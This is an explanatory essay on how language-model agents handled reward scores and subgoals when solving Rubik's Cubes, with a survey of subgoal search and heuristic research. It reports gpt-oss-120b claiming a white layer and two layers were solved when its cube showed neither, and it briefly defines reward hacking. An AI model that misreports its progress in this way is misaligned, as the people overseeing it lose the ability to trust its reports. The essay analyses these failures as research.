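GPT-5 knew how to search systematically, as that beam search shows. In the stalled run it had the string, could test for a solved cube, and had computation to spare. It seems to have focused on raising the score because it was given one. This is a plausible way for a score to hurt a capable agent, and the opening of GPT-5's plan supports it. But this is only one run, and GPT-5 also failed a quarter of the short cubes when it had no reward.

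### Would another score have worked?

Claude's cube was easier than either of GPT-5's, and the sticker score would have misled a simple climber on the cube where GPT-5 stalled. The transcripts therefore don't show that the sticker score is a good guide or that the staged score is a bad one.

From that starting position the sticker score is 30. The correct first turn, F', raises it to 32, but D' raises it to 34, more than any other turn. A climber that always takes the best single turn would therefore begin with D'. Its next two turns would be F', raising the score to 39, and D' again, raising it to 40. It would then stop, because all 12 turns lower the score from there. The score would have risen at every step, but the cube would be six quarter turns from solved instead of three.

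The face score, the crudest of the three, would have worked best with GPT-5's program. No single turn from the start finishes a face, so the program would have tried pairs of turns next. The pair F' and D' finishes two faces, for a gain of 2, and no other pair does as well. In the second round, F' finishes the other four faces, so the program would have solved the cube without a shake.

The face score led to the solution here because it offered no small gains that could take the program off course. On a cube with a longer solution, the same lack of small gains would leave a hill-climbing program with nothing to follow. We therefore can't rank the scores from this one cube, but it does show that a finer score can be worse than a coarse one for a program that takes the first improvement it finds. This may also be why GPT-5 solved more of the short string cubes with the face score than with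 either of the others, if it often wrote programs like this one, but three transcripts are too few to tell whether it did.

### The right peak and a poor route

Gao and colleagues present the stalled run as a conflict between a simplistic reward and an advanced agent's reasoning. It is fair to call the score misleading, although it did not reward the wrong thing. Both versions of the staged score reach 7 only when the cube is solved. GPT-5 collected almost no points and never engaged in reward hacking, where an agent collects points for something useless.

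In this failure, the highest score did mark the goal, but the score was a poor guide to reaching it. Under the written definition, the score stayed flat until the cube was solved. Under the version that fits the logs, a wrong step worth one point was available from the same position as a correct pair of turns worth five, and a vast plateau lay beyond. In either case, the remedy was more search from the right starting point. Looking one more turn ahead would have been enough if GPT-5 had done so before it began to shake the cube.

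## How did the agent give up the score and choose its own subgoals?

GPT-5 spent six of its 20 steps trying to raise the staged score. In step 8 it gave up, writing that "the heuristic-based approaches failed to make progress" and that it would aim directly at subgoals instead, starting with the white cross on the bottom face. A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition that an agent can check and tries to meet on the way to the goal.

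Gao and colleagues treat the change as a return to GPT-5's own reasoning, but the log supports only part of that account.

### Building the white cross

GPT-5 wrote the cross as conditions on eight stickers, two for each of its four edge pieces.

The program first worked on the edges one at a time, trying sequences of up to six quarter turns until that edge's two stickers were right. If the cross was still incomplete, it searched for a sequence of up to seven turns that made all eight stickers right at once. It never turned the same face twice in a row. The turning command returned a reward each time, but the program never used it.

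The log doesn't list the turns, but the code and the starting string are enough to work them out by hand, and they lead to exactly the final string in the log:

| Search | Turns | Edges in place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | front |
| Right edge | F B F L F R | right, back |
| Left edge | F B F B L | right, left |
| Whole cross | F B F B R' F R | all four |

The program accepted the first sequence that worked, even if it was longer than necessary. For example, B and R alone would have placed the right edge. The searches for single edges also ignored the other edges. Placing the right edge moved the front edge out of place and happened to put the back edge in place. Placing the left edge then displaced the back edge. The search for the whole cross had to restore the displaced edges.

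Even so, the whole procedure took fewer than 1,700 quarter turns, including the ones it tried and reversed. The climbing program that stalled had used about 200,000.

The published log stops at step 9, where GPT-5 planned to place the four white corners, and does not show a solved cube. The final string has 24 stickers on the correct face, up from 14, but no finished face. Gao and colleagues write in their list of case studies that the agent "only succeeds after abandoning" the reward, but the only success they document is the cross. GPT-5 had 11 steps left after step 9, so it may well have solved the cube. But it would have needed more than this program, because the usual way of inserting an edge into the middle layer takes eight turns, one more than the longest sequence the program tried.

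### Were the subgoals its own?

GPT-5 had stopped using the score to choose turns, but it kept the score's order of stages, in which the white cross comes first and the white corners second. It also still treated the score as a sign of progress. At the start of step 9, it wrote that the cross had "increased the heuristic to 1", although the program hadn't printed the score, so GPT-5 must have worked it out itself.

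For the last search, the old score and the new subgoal were nearly the same test. Under the paper's written definition, the score goes from 0 to 1 when all eight stickers are right, so the search could have added up the rewards and stopped when the total reached 1. It would have found the same seven turns. But if the real code counts a cross on any face, as the logs suggest, the search might have stopped earlier at a different cross.

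The search depth changed much more. GPT-5's first climbing program looked two turns ahead, but the white cross was at least four turns away when step 8 began, so a single two-turn search could not have reached it, whatever its target.

The conditions for single edges changed the target, since the staged score gives nothing for an incomplete cross. They helped a little, leaving two edges in place instead of one. But GPT-5 changed the target, the depth and the pruning together, so one run can't show which change mattered most. Gao and colleagues did not test this by starting from the same string and changing only the target, then only the depth.

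### The same switch without a score

Another transcript makes it less likely that GPT-5 had detected a bad proxy. In that run, gpt-oss-120b worked on a cube of depth 8 and received no reward. It started searching every sequence of up to five moves, but the interpreter stopped the search, which could not have solved the cube even if it had finished. After two more failed attempts, gpt-oss-120b wrote that brute force had hit the interpreter's limits and that it would build the white cross step by step. GPT-5 made the same change one step later in its own run.

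In this case, there was no score that could have caused the agent's behavior. Gao and colleagues also report that agents that rely on search usually begin with heuristics that take little compute, turn to large searches when those fail, and rarely abandon search for a method people use. These models may sometimes fall back on a familiar method after repeated failure, whatever was guiding them before. This case also suggests that GPT-5 didn't need the staged score to think of the cross, which is where most beginners' guides start.

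gpt-oss-120b still failed after the switch. Its map of the cube had the back face upside down, so it matched stickers that belong to different pieces. The test in its first cross-building program also accepted any white sticker in the right place without checking the colour beside it. After that program ran, only two of the four edge places on the bottom face had white stickers. Two steps later, gpt-oss-120b referred to the white layer as complete, and in step 10 it wrote that two layers were solved.

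In step 13 the agent noticed that "earlier mappings had mistakes" and rewrote the program, but the new map still had the back face upside down. The final string doesn't even contain a white cross. GPT-5 had chosen nearly the same subgoal, but its list of eight stickers was correct.

### Noticing that progress has stopped

To drop a bad score for a good reason, an agent has to notice that it isn't making progress and work out that the cause is the score rather than the search. It also needs an alternative to try and a way to tell whether that alternative works.

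GPT-5 easily noticed the problem because the total gain its program printed was almost always 0. The problem would have been harder to notice with the sticker score, since a simple hill climber could have kept raising that score while moving away from the solution.

Psychologists have studied a similar trap in the nine-dot problem, in which people try to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Fewer than 5 per cent succeed. The solution needs lines that run beyond the square, and the traditional explanation is that people assume they have to stay inside it. *When insight just won't come* (Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor, 2001) reports that visual hints failed in three experiments, which suggests that this assumption is not the whole difficulty, since a good hint should have corrected it.

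The same three psychologists proposed a *progress-monitoring* theory, which resembles hill climbing. According to the theory, people choose the line that covers the most new dots, then compare the result with the rate they need to solve the puzzle. If they fall short, they look for a different approach. How soon this happens depends partly on how many lines ahead they can plan.

The solver notices the failure late because the first three lines each cover enough dots. Four lines must cover nine dots, an average of 2.25 each. A line along the top of the square covers three, leaving six dots for three lines, or two each. The right side and the bottom then add two each, so the solver still seems to be on track after three lines. But two dots remain, and no single line from there can reach both.

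This implies that a first line that stays inside the square should sometimes help more than one that runs outside it, if it makes the failure obvious sooner. For example, after a diagonal through three dots, a person who stays inside the square falls short on the third line instead of the fourth. The psychologists found that people given a first line inside the square solved the problem more often than people given one that ran outside, even though the outside line is part of a solution.

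Later work found that people with better spatial working memory were more likely to draw outside the square, as we would expect if planning ahead matters. Critics object that the problem is probably hard for several reasons and that single-cause explanations have a poor record.

If language models behave similarly, a score that stays at zero might do less lasting harm than one that keeps rewarding small, useless gains. No one has tested this on the cube. GPT-5's run fits the theory only loosely. GPT-5 replaced its search method soon after each failure, as the theory would predict, but it tried to raise the same score for six steps before changing the target.

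### Deciding what to blame

A stalled score alone doesn't show what caused the stall. Looking one turn further ahead from the start would have been enough on GPT-5's original cube, so GPT-5 was at most half right to blame "heuristic-based approaches". The new program worked partly because GPT-5 also fixed the search.

An agent can also give up on a good idea too soon. *Agon* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to carry out research projects, reports agents that declared an idea infeasible after one negative experiment, when a bug was the more likely explanation. It also reports agents that kept training with the same features and settings despite repeated mediocre results. These are the developers' observations, without counts, but they suggest that language models can both give up too soon and persist too long.

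The best controlled evidence comes from Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents questions about fictional worlds, each with a small collection of documents to search. Before an agent started, they filled its history with ten fruitless search steps. Comparison runs began with a neutral history of the same shape and length. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched to the productive line of inquiry when at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from that line.

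The fruitless history made eight of the nine models tested switch less often. In seven of them, the switching rate fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points; Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 100 per cent to 85. The rate fell by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next and did not change in MiniMax M2.5. Most models still switched most of the time, but a record of failure made some of them less likely to, beyond any effect of a longer history. Whether Xiao and Yu described the earlier work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference.

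This differs somewhat from how people keep investing in failing projects. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations for that behavior, including money already spent, a feeling of responsibility for the original decision, and a belief that the project is nearly finished. GPT-5 had no reason to think it was nearly finished with a score of 0, though a sticker score of 40 out of 54 might have given it one.

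*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b, the model that switched to the white cross. Mentioning an earlier investment changed how often it chose to continue a project by less than two percentage points under every condition, compared with about 35 points for people. But the project descriptions stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. An agent in the middle of a search has to discover this for itself, which is probably harder than stopping once it knows.

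Agents often seem to fail to make this kind of change. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a test of long tasks whose rules the agent has to discover, includes a manual review of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent settled too early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. In 13, it kept repeating actions despite feedback that they were invalid. A run could show both problems. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes similar behaviour on a mechanical puzzle box, where an agent would go through the same series of joints repeatedly. It usually broke out of the loop eventually, but often too late to open the box within its action limit.

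We can't tell from either source how often agents recognise a dead end. The review of 47 runs covers only failures, so it leaves out every run in which Gemini changed its approach in time.

### Finding something better

An agent can correctly predict that its plan will fail and still follow it because it has no better one. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a simulated robot arm. One task was to move two cubes to positions in mid-air, one above the other. The agent had three attempts and wrote notes for itself as it worked.

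After the first attempt, the agent guessed that there was an invisible support under the cubes. In case there wasn't, it planned to rest one cube on the other, but noted that this would put only one of the two in position. The second attempt showed that there was no support. The agent then stuck to an approach that, by its own notes, could not succeed. The solution was to stack the cubes and lift them together. Ghugare and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it is a useful contrast with the cube puzzle, where GPT-5 could fall back on a method it had surely met many times in training. A less familiar puzzle might have left it with only the score to guide it.

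Switching also helps only if the agent moves to something better. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill a fishing net and can abandon one goal for another. People tend to keep a goal for too long, but Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched more often than the game required. When Centaur and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a goal, they were less likely than people to choose the best alternative, and they completed fewer goals overall.

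An agent that can't check its work may do no better by reconsidering it. Anand and Shareghi (2025), in *Cube Bench*, showed models a cube one move from solved and gave them four moves to choose from. They then asked six of the models to reflect on their answers, without revealing which move was right. Accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points for the three Qwen models and fell by 15 for GLM-4.5V. Each model also abandoned between 40 and 78 per cent of its correct answers.

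Anand and Shareghi also tested recovery from mistakes. They started models on cubes three moves from solved, waited for the first error, and then allowed six more moves, each again chosen from a list of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40 per cent of these cubes, and the other models solved between none and 8 per cent. Gemini's figure is very uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from 12 to 77 per cent, which corresponds to two successes in five attempts.

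No model recovered on its first move after an error, but no single move could have solved the cube, because a wrong first move leaves it at least three moves from solved. The test also allowed no code, so it measures how well a model can repair a position by judging one move at a time, whereas GPT-5 had a program that could try hundreds of sequences and undo them.

A separate test suggests why repair was so hard. Anand and Shareghi asked the models whether a given move would bring the cube closer to solved, take it further away, or leave the distance unchanged. Gemini was right 79 per cent of the time when the cube was one move from solved and 62 per cent when it was three moves away. The other models did little better than guessing. Across the seven models, accuracy on this test at one move from solved correlated almost perfectly with success at choosing moves, but mostly because Gemini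 was so far ahead of the rest.

GPT-5's program could search for the cross without knowing in advance which turns were good, because it compared the string with the eight stickers after every turn it tried.

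## Why can subgoals work when a score fails?

GPT-5 searched for the white cross without using the reward, and the search still took fewer than 1,700 quarter turns. Trying sequences blindly is practical when the target is close. A good subgoal provides such a target, which can cut the work of a search by a factor of thousands.

### Shorter searches

Suppose someone marks points that divide a solution of d moves into k equal parts, and the agent searches for each point in turn. With branching factor b, it then runs k searches of depth d/k, so the number of sequences is about

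k · b^(d/k)

instead of the b^d of a single search. Dividing the path shrinks the exponent, while the extra searches only multiply the result. These are the figures for a cube that is eight quarter turns from solved, where b = 12:

| Number of searches | Turns in each | Sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 429,981,696 |
| 2 | 4 | 41,472 |
| 4 | 2 | 576 |
| 8 | 1 | 96 |

Setting a subgoal for every turn, as in the last row, requires the least search, but whoever supplied those subgoals must already have solved the cube. In practice, subgoals have to be far enough apart that someone can know them in advance, but close enough that the agent can search from one to the next.

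The longest gap accounts for most of the search. If the only intermediate subgoal comes after two turns, the agent still has to search six turns deep, which means nearly three million sequences, about 72 times as many as with a subgoal halfway.

Subgoals don't have to lie on the shortest path. If they split the problem into three searches of four turns each, the solution is 12 turns long instead of eight, but the agent tries far fewer sequences, only 62,208.

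All this assumes that the agent can reach the subgoals in order without losing what it has already achieved. The four-letter puzzle meets this condition if the subgoals are to put A first, then B second, then C third. From CBAD, two swaps bring A to the front, giving CABD and then ACBD. One more swap puts B second and solves the puzzle. Moving B never disturbs A, because it only involves letters to the right of A.

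The number of correct letters along this route is 2, 1, 2 and then 4. The drop from 2 to 1 stops a hill climber, but an agent looking for a row with A in front doesn't check the score on the way.

Even a single subgoal can be too far away for plain breadth-first search in longer rows, since A might be 19 swaps from the front of a row of 20 letters. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (2012), deal with this by discarding states that contain nothing new. The simplest version of their search would keep a row only if some letter is in a place it has not occupied in any earlier row. There are 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of letter and place, so the search keeps at most about 400 of the 2.4 × 10^18 possible rows. A planner that used this kind of search to split goals into subgoals, with no estimate of distance, was competitive with best-first search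 guided by heuristics.

### When finishing one stage breaks another

*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if an agent can achieve them in some order without having to undo any. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, an early AI program, depended on this property. The letter puzzle's subgoals have it, but the natural subgoals of a Rubik's Cube do not. Once some pieces are in place, a solver generally has to move them again to place the others, and Korf notes that every published method for solving the cube did this.

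(Strictly speaking, the cube does have serializable subgoals, such as "one move closer to solved". But nobody can check that condition without a search or a table of every position, which is the same difficulty as in the last row of the table above.)

A score that counts finished stages has to fall before it can rise. When the bottom layer is complete, the staged score is 2 under its written definition with white as the bottom. The beginner's next task is to insert four edges into the middle layer. One standard sequence for inserting an edge is U R U' R' U' F' U F. The scores after the first seven turns are 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The eighth turn brings the score back to 2, or raises it to 3 if this was the last of the four edges. For each of the other three edges, the rewards for a perfect insertion add up to zero.

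Korf also tested whether a different score might do better. The 2×2×2 cube has only corner pieces and 3,674,160 states, so a breadth-first search can find every state's true distance from solved. The average is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. Korf then tried four scores:

- the number of pieces in the right place and facing the right way
- separate points for place and direction
- the number of neighbouring pairs that were correct relative to each other
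- the total number of moves needed to fix each piece on its own

For almost every value of every score, the average distance was within 10 per cent of 8.76. The main exceptions were states that scored closest to the solved cube, which were further away than average.

A score can be useful in the few states near the goal even if these averages don't show it. The sticker score, for example, guided Claude through its last two turns. But on a typical scrambled cube, improving any of these four scores doesn't indicate progress. Korf concluded that any useful score would probably have to be complicated.

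The alternative was to store sequences of moves, which Korf calls *macros*. A macro can break earlier subgoals along the way, but it restores them all by the end and achieves one more. The edge insertion above is an example. Korf's solver places the pieces one at a time in a fixed order. For each piece, it looks up the macro for the piece's position and orientation in a table and applies it, so it never has to search.

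The table is surprisingly small. On the 2×2×2 cube, the solver can treat one corner as fixed. The next corner can be in any of seven places and face any of three ways, which makes 21 cases. The corners after that have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases, and the last one is then bound to be right. In each group, one case needs no macro because the corner is already correct, so the table needs

20 + 17 + 14 + 11 + 8 + 5 = 75 macros.

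The number of states is 21 × 18 × 15 × 12 × 9 × 6 = 3,674,160. So the table grows with the sum of the cases, while the number of states grows with their product. For the full 3×3×3 cube, Korf needed 238 macros of up to 14 moves each. The solutions averaged about 86 moves, compared with 125 for ten people in an informal survey.

The program has to search for the macros, but the depth of that search depends on the longest gap between consecutive subgoals, not on the distance to the solved cube. Korf compares this to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where the widest gap between stones matters more than the width of the stream. The program can also halve the depth by searching from both ends. Learning the whole table then takes about as much work as solving a single cube by searching from subgoal to subgoal.

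The method works only if the effect of a move on each piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it in the solving order. The cube qualifies because where a turn sends a piece depends only on where the piece was. But it can be very hard to tell whether an unfamiliar problem qualifies. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that deciding this in general is PSPACE-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to do it quickly in every case.

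### Subgoals from a neural network

Korf chose the subgoals and left the program to find the macros. In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) introduced kSubS, a method that learns to propose subgoals as well. They tested it on the Rubik's Cube, on Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares) and on INT, a set of problems about proving inequalities.

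The main component is a *subgoal generator*, a neural network that takes the current state and proposes several states about k moves closer to the solution. Czechowski and colleagues trained it on recorded solutions, with a state as the input and the state k moves later as the correct answer. For the cube, k was 4 and the recorded solutions were random 30-turn scrambles played backwards. Each proposal specifies the whole cube, unlike a condition such as having a white cross, which many arrangements satisfy.

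A second network, the *low-level policy*, chooses moves that should lead from the current state to the proposed one. If it doesn't reach that state within a fixed number of moves (seven on the cube), the program discards the proposal. On the cube and INT, this check removed about half of all proposals.

A third network, the *value function*, estimates how close a state is to the goal. The fourth component is the *planner*, which in the main version is best-first search. It repeatedly takes the subgoal with the best value and uses the generator to produce further subgoals from there. The learned score therefore affects which subgoals the planner chooses, but not which moves connect them.

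On INT problems with 15-step proofs, kSubS solved 91 per cent within a budget of 400 states, while best-first search over single steps solved 47 per cent. On 12 by 12 Sokoban boards, with a budget of 5,000 states, kSubS solved 93 per cent and best-first search 83 per cent. The difference was largest on Rubik's Cube, where kSubS solved nearly every cube and best-first search solved fewer than one in ten.

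That last result did not hold up when Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) rewrote the programs from scratch and trained them on the same kind of reversed scrambles. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, they report that the two approaches did about equally well. They suspect that the earlier work had not trained the value function enough, which would have hurt ordinary search far more than subgoal search.

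Distant subgoals save more work, but the generator is more likely to get them wrong. *Fast and Precise* (Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues, 2022) describes an adaptive version called AdaSubS, which has several generators trained for different distances. The planner tries shorter distances only when it has run out of states to expand with the longest. In the Sokoban tests, it used the eight-move generator 91.8 per cent of the time, the four-move one 7.4 per cent and the two-move one 0.8 per cent.

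AdaSubS also has a *verifier*, a network that estimates whether the low-level policy could reach a proposed subgoal. If the estimate is clearly high or clearly low, the program accepts or rejects the subgoal immediately. Otherwise, it runs the policy to find out. The verifier does not assess whether a subgoal is worth reaching.

With a budget of 50 states, AdaSubS solved 59 per cent of the INT problems, while kSubS solved 4 per cent at best. With 1,000 states, AdaSubS solved 96 per cent and kSubS 92. Removing the verifier lowered AdaSubS's success rate by 7.5 percentage points at the small budget and barely changed it at the large one, so most of the gain came from mixing subgoals at different distances.

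The order in which the planner tries the distances also mattered. A variant that always chose the state with the best value, then used the longest distance not yet tried there, solved only 39.5 per cent of the problems within 50 states. Zawalski and colleagues (2022) suggest that when the value function overrates a region, this variant wastes effort trying every distance there, while AdaSubS searches elsewhere first.

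### Adding noise to the score

Subgoals can also make an unreliable value function easier to use. Suppose that each estimate contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. One correct move raises the true value by 1, but the difference between the two estimates has an error with standard deviation σ√2. If the errors are normally distributed, a correct move seems to make things worse with probability

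Φ(−1/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a jump of k correct moves, the probability is Φ(−k/(σ√2)). The real change is k times as large, but the error is no larger.

Czechowski and colleagues measured this on the solutions their program found for INT. The estimated value fell on 32 per cent of single steps but only 2 per cent of four-step jumps. Given the 32 per cent figure, the formula gives about 3 per cent for four-step jumps, so this simple model fits well.

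They also built an artificial test, a six-dimensional grid with ten positions along each axis, and added random errors to the true distance from the goal. When the errors had a standard deviation of 20, best-first search over single steps succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time, while kSubS with four-step subgoals succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time. But the generator in this test always included one of the best possible subgoals among its proposals, which a real generator has to learn to do.

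Zawalski and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic version on the Rubik's Cube, Sokoban and the N-Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They trained the networks on recorded solutions. The main text gives a figure of about 500,000 for each type of problem, but the appendix gives lower figures for these three puzzles. Every method used the same value function. The search budget counted every state visited, including the states between subgoals.

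During the search, the experimenters added normally distributed noise to each value estimate. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 100, the estimates were effectively random. The experimenters compared kSubS and AdaSubS with three methods that search one move at a time: best-first search, A* (which also counts the moves already made) and Monte Carlo tree search. All three used a trained policy network to pick out promising moves.

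Without added noise, best-first search solved nearly every problem. As the noise increased, its success rate fell, in some cases to zero. The other two single-move methods behaved similarly. Even with random values, kSubS still solved between 40 and 90 per cent of the problems, depending on the puzzle, and AdaSubS did almost as well as before.

One explanation is that value estimates taken several moves apart are more likely to rise steadily along a correct path. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with one example. They also prove a theorem about a related quantity, the expected progress of a search that always picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. The theorem assumes that each candidate's true progress is uniformly distributed between k moves backwards and k moves forwards, and that the error in its estimated value is uniformly distributed between −σ and σ.

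With m candidates and an error much larger than k, the formula reduces to roughly

expected progress ≈ m k² / (6σ)

for each choice. With three candidates and σ = 20, choosing between single moves gives 0.025 moves of progress per action. Choosing between eight-move subgoals gives 1.6 by this approximation, or 1.4 by the exact formula. Since each choice then takes eight actions, that is about 0.175 per action, seven times as much as for single moves. With perfect estimates, both searches would gain half a move per action, so in this model the advantage comes entirely from coping with errors.

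The theorem assumes that the quality of the subgoals doesn't decline with distance, but in practice it does. The original kSubS worked best with subgoals three moves away on INT and four moves away on the cube. Its success rate fell when Czechowski and colleagues increased the distance further.

Another, simpler reason AdaSubS did so well in the noise experiment is that it hardly used the value function. Each generator proposed only one subgoal at a time, so there was usually nothing to choose between. The program followed one subgoal after another until it got stuck, and only then used the values to pick a state to continue from. At the highest noise level, that choice was random.

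The experiment therefore shows that a well-trained generator can guide a search when the score is useless. It is weaker evidence that the distance between subgoals filters out noise, because the noise affected only the value function, which the single-move methods relied on much more than AdaSubS did. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) point out that a single-move search could use the same strategy, following its policy until it gets stuck and then restarting from a random state. They didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the advantage depends on subgoals.

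### When the advantage disappears

The value function can also mislead without added noise. In another experiment, Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained the networks on cube solutions from four sources. A beginner's method typically took 150 to 200 moves, CFOP (a faster method that speedcubers use) about 100, and a computer solver 20 to 40. The fourth source was reversed 20-move scrambles.

The value function learned a mixture of these styles. For a scrambled cube, it often predicted a fairly short solution, like those the computer solver would find. But once a search had built the first recognisable layer, the function identified the beginner's method or CFOP and predicted nearly 100 more moves. An agent following either method would therefore seem to move away from the goal for tens of moves while making progress. The staged score had a similar problem, but here the misleading score came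 from training data rather than a designer.

The single-move methods usually failed to get through this stretch. The subgoal methods could cross about 30 moves of it with five six-move subgoals, and they did much better overall. But their advantage disappeared when all the training data came from one source. With only the beginner's solutions, best-first search did as well as AdaSubS. With only reversed scrambles, the subgoal methods were ahead on small budgets, but best-first search overtook them on larger ones.

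For the beginner's solutions, a consistent value function was enough to guide a search through well over 100 single moves. This is surprising, because a common argument for subgoals is that they help with long tasks. If a score rises reliably along the route, the agent has little need for subgoals.

Subgoals seem to help more when an agent has too many similar moves to choose from. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) gave their programs 100 copies of each cube move, making 1,200 in all. The single-move methods' success rates fell below 35 per cent, because their policy's top-ranked moves were often copies of the same one. The subgoal methods were barely affected, since their generators propose states instead of moves. This setup is artificial, but theorem proving has a similar difficulty, with up to a million possible steps to choose from in INT.

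Comparisons of this kind can also make subgoals look better than they are, because some studies count only the subgoals and not the states between them. For example, an agent crossing an empty room 100 squares wide might need one subgoal, the far side, but it must still take about 100 steps. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) found that HIPS, another subgoal method, looked efficient when they counted only subgoals but visited over 100 times as many states as kSubS or ordinary search.

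### When the subgoal is wrong

A bad subgoal can mislead an agent just as a bad score can. Czechowski and colleagues checked the subgoals their generator proposed on small Sokoban boards, where they could calculate the true distance to the solution. Just over 65 per cent were closer to the solution, but 17 per cent were further away. Another 5 per cent made the puzzle unsolvable, for example by leaving a box stuck in a corner.

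Longer subgoals are riskier on unfamiliar problems. When Zawalski and colleagues (2024) doubled the length of kSubS's subgoals in Sokoban, kSubS still did better than the single-move methods on ordinary boards. Its performance collapsed on unfamiliar layouts, probably because the generator proposed more invalid or unreachable states. A single-move search avoids this problem because it chooses only from legal moves.

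Even so, the subgoal methods ran into fewer dead ends overall. In the same study, dead ends made up 18.5 per cent of the states that best-first search visited and 8.9 per cent of those that AdaSubS visited. kSubS also got out of them faster. On 128 boards, it entered dead ends on three and explored 118 states there, while best-first search entered them on 18 and explored 4,431. When a box was stuck, the generator tended to propose states where it was free again. The low-level policy could not reach those states, so the program dropped that line of search.

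Unlike GPT-5, each of these programs had the help of networks trained on thousands of solutions to one type of problem, and none was a language-model agent. We therefore can't infer from the experiments from 2021 to 2024 how well a language model would choose subgoals for a problem that few people have written about.

A poorly chosen subgoal can set an agent back badly, as the letter puzzle shows. Suppose an agent at CBAD decides to put D first. A search for this subgoal would easily find the three swaps needed, but they produce DCBA, the row furthest from the solution. The number of correct letters falls from 2 to 0 along the way, so here the score would have been a useful warning.

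## What makes a heuristic a good guide in symbolic search?

Whether a score helps depends partly on the search that uses it. Planners write h(s) for the estimated distance remaining from state s, so lower values are better. A more accurate estimate is generally a better guide for the search method A*, but it can be a much worse one for the best-first search described earlier, which planners call *greedy*.

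### Size for A*, order for greedy search

A* explores the state with the lowest total

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the number of moves already made. If h never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* is certain to find a shortest solution. Suppose it has reached the goal in 12 moves when a route of 10 exists. Some state on the shorter route is still on its list with a total of at most 10, so A* explores that state before it accepts the longer solution. Planners call a heuristic of this kind *admissible*.

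A* has to explore every state it finds whose path length so far plus estimated remaining distance is below the length of the shortest solution. Higher estimates leave fewer such states. The prevailing wisdom for admissible heuristics is therefore that "bigger is better", according to Wilt and Ruml's *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (2016).

Greedy search ignores g and goes by h alone. Only the order of the estimates matters to it, so multiplying them all by a thousand would change nothing. The letter puzzle shows how this can go wrong. From CBAD, three swaps are possible, and here are two invented estimates for the rows they produce:

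| Row | True distance | Close estimate | Crude estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCAD | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| CABD | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| CBDA | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Both estimates are admissible, and the close one is more accurate for every row. But it sends a greedy search to CBDA, the only row that lies in the wrong direction. The crude estimate is very inaccurate, at a tenth of the true distance, but it guides the search perfectly because it ranks the rows in the same order as the true distance does.

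With the close estimate, A* would also try CBDA first. But each further swap adds 1 to g, and A* never explores a row whose total exceeds 3, the length of the shortest solution, so it can go at most three swaps the wrong way. A greedy search continues for as long as the estimates stay low. With the crude estimate, A* is little better than breadth-first search, because the estimates are too small for it to rule out many rows.

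Wilt and Ruml found the same conflict in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version had 12 disks and four pegs. They used *pattern databases*, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle that leaves some pieces out. One heuristic looked up the eight largest disks and ignored the rest. The other added the distance for the four smallest disks, which brings the estimate closer to the truth and keeps it admissible. These are the average numbers of states explored over 51 random starting positions:

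| Heuristic | A* | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest disks | 4,618,913 | 771 |
| Eight largest plus four smallest | 2,153,558 | 36,023 |

The extra information halved the work for A* but multiplied it by 47 for greedy search. When the estimate is based only on the large disks, the small disks can always be moved out of the way without changing it. The small disks can be arranged on the four pegs in 4^4 = 256 ways, so the search explores at most 256 states before it finds one with a lower estimate.

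Adding the small disks disrupts this smooth descent. Wilt and Ruml illustrate this with two states. In the first, the large disks are one move from their places but the small disks are scattered, for a total of 10. In the second, the small disks are on the target peg but the large disks are nine moves away, for a total of 9. Greedy search expands the second state first, although the small disks will have to leave the target peg again before the large ones can reach it. When Wilt and Ruml gave the small disks the highest move cost, the gap grew to 730 states against 559,250.

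Even tables of the same size can differ greatly in how well they guide greedy search. In a sliding puzzle with 11 tiles, one table tracked the six tiles along two outer edges, in an L shape, and another tracked six tiles in a checkerboard pattern. A* explored about 14 per cent more states with the checkerboard, while greedy search explored 45 times as many, 11,583 instead of 258. Once the L is complete, a search can place the other tiles without moving it, but it usually has to break up a correct checkerboard to finish the puzzle.

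### Measuring the order

A designer who wants to predict which heuristics will suit greedy search can measure how well they rank states. Kendall's τ compares every possible pair of states:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The coefficient τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a backwards one. The 24 rows of the letter puzzle form 276 pairs. Counting correct letters puts 135 of them in the right order and 44 in the wrong order, and the other 97 tie in either the count or the true distance. So τ = (135 − 44) / 276, or about 0.33.

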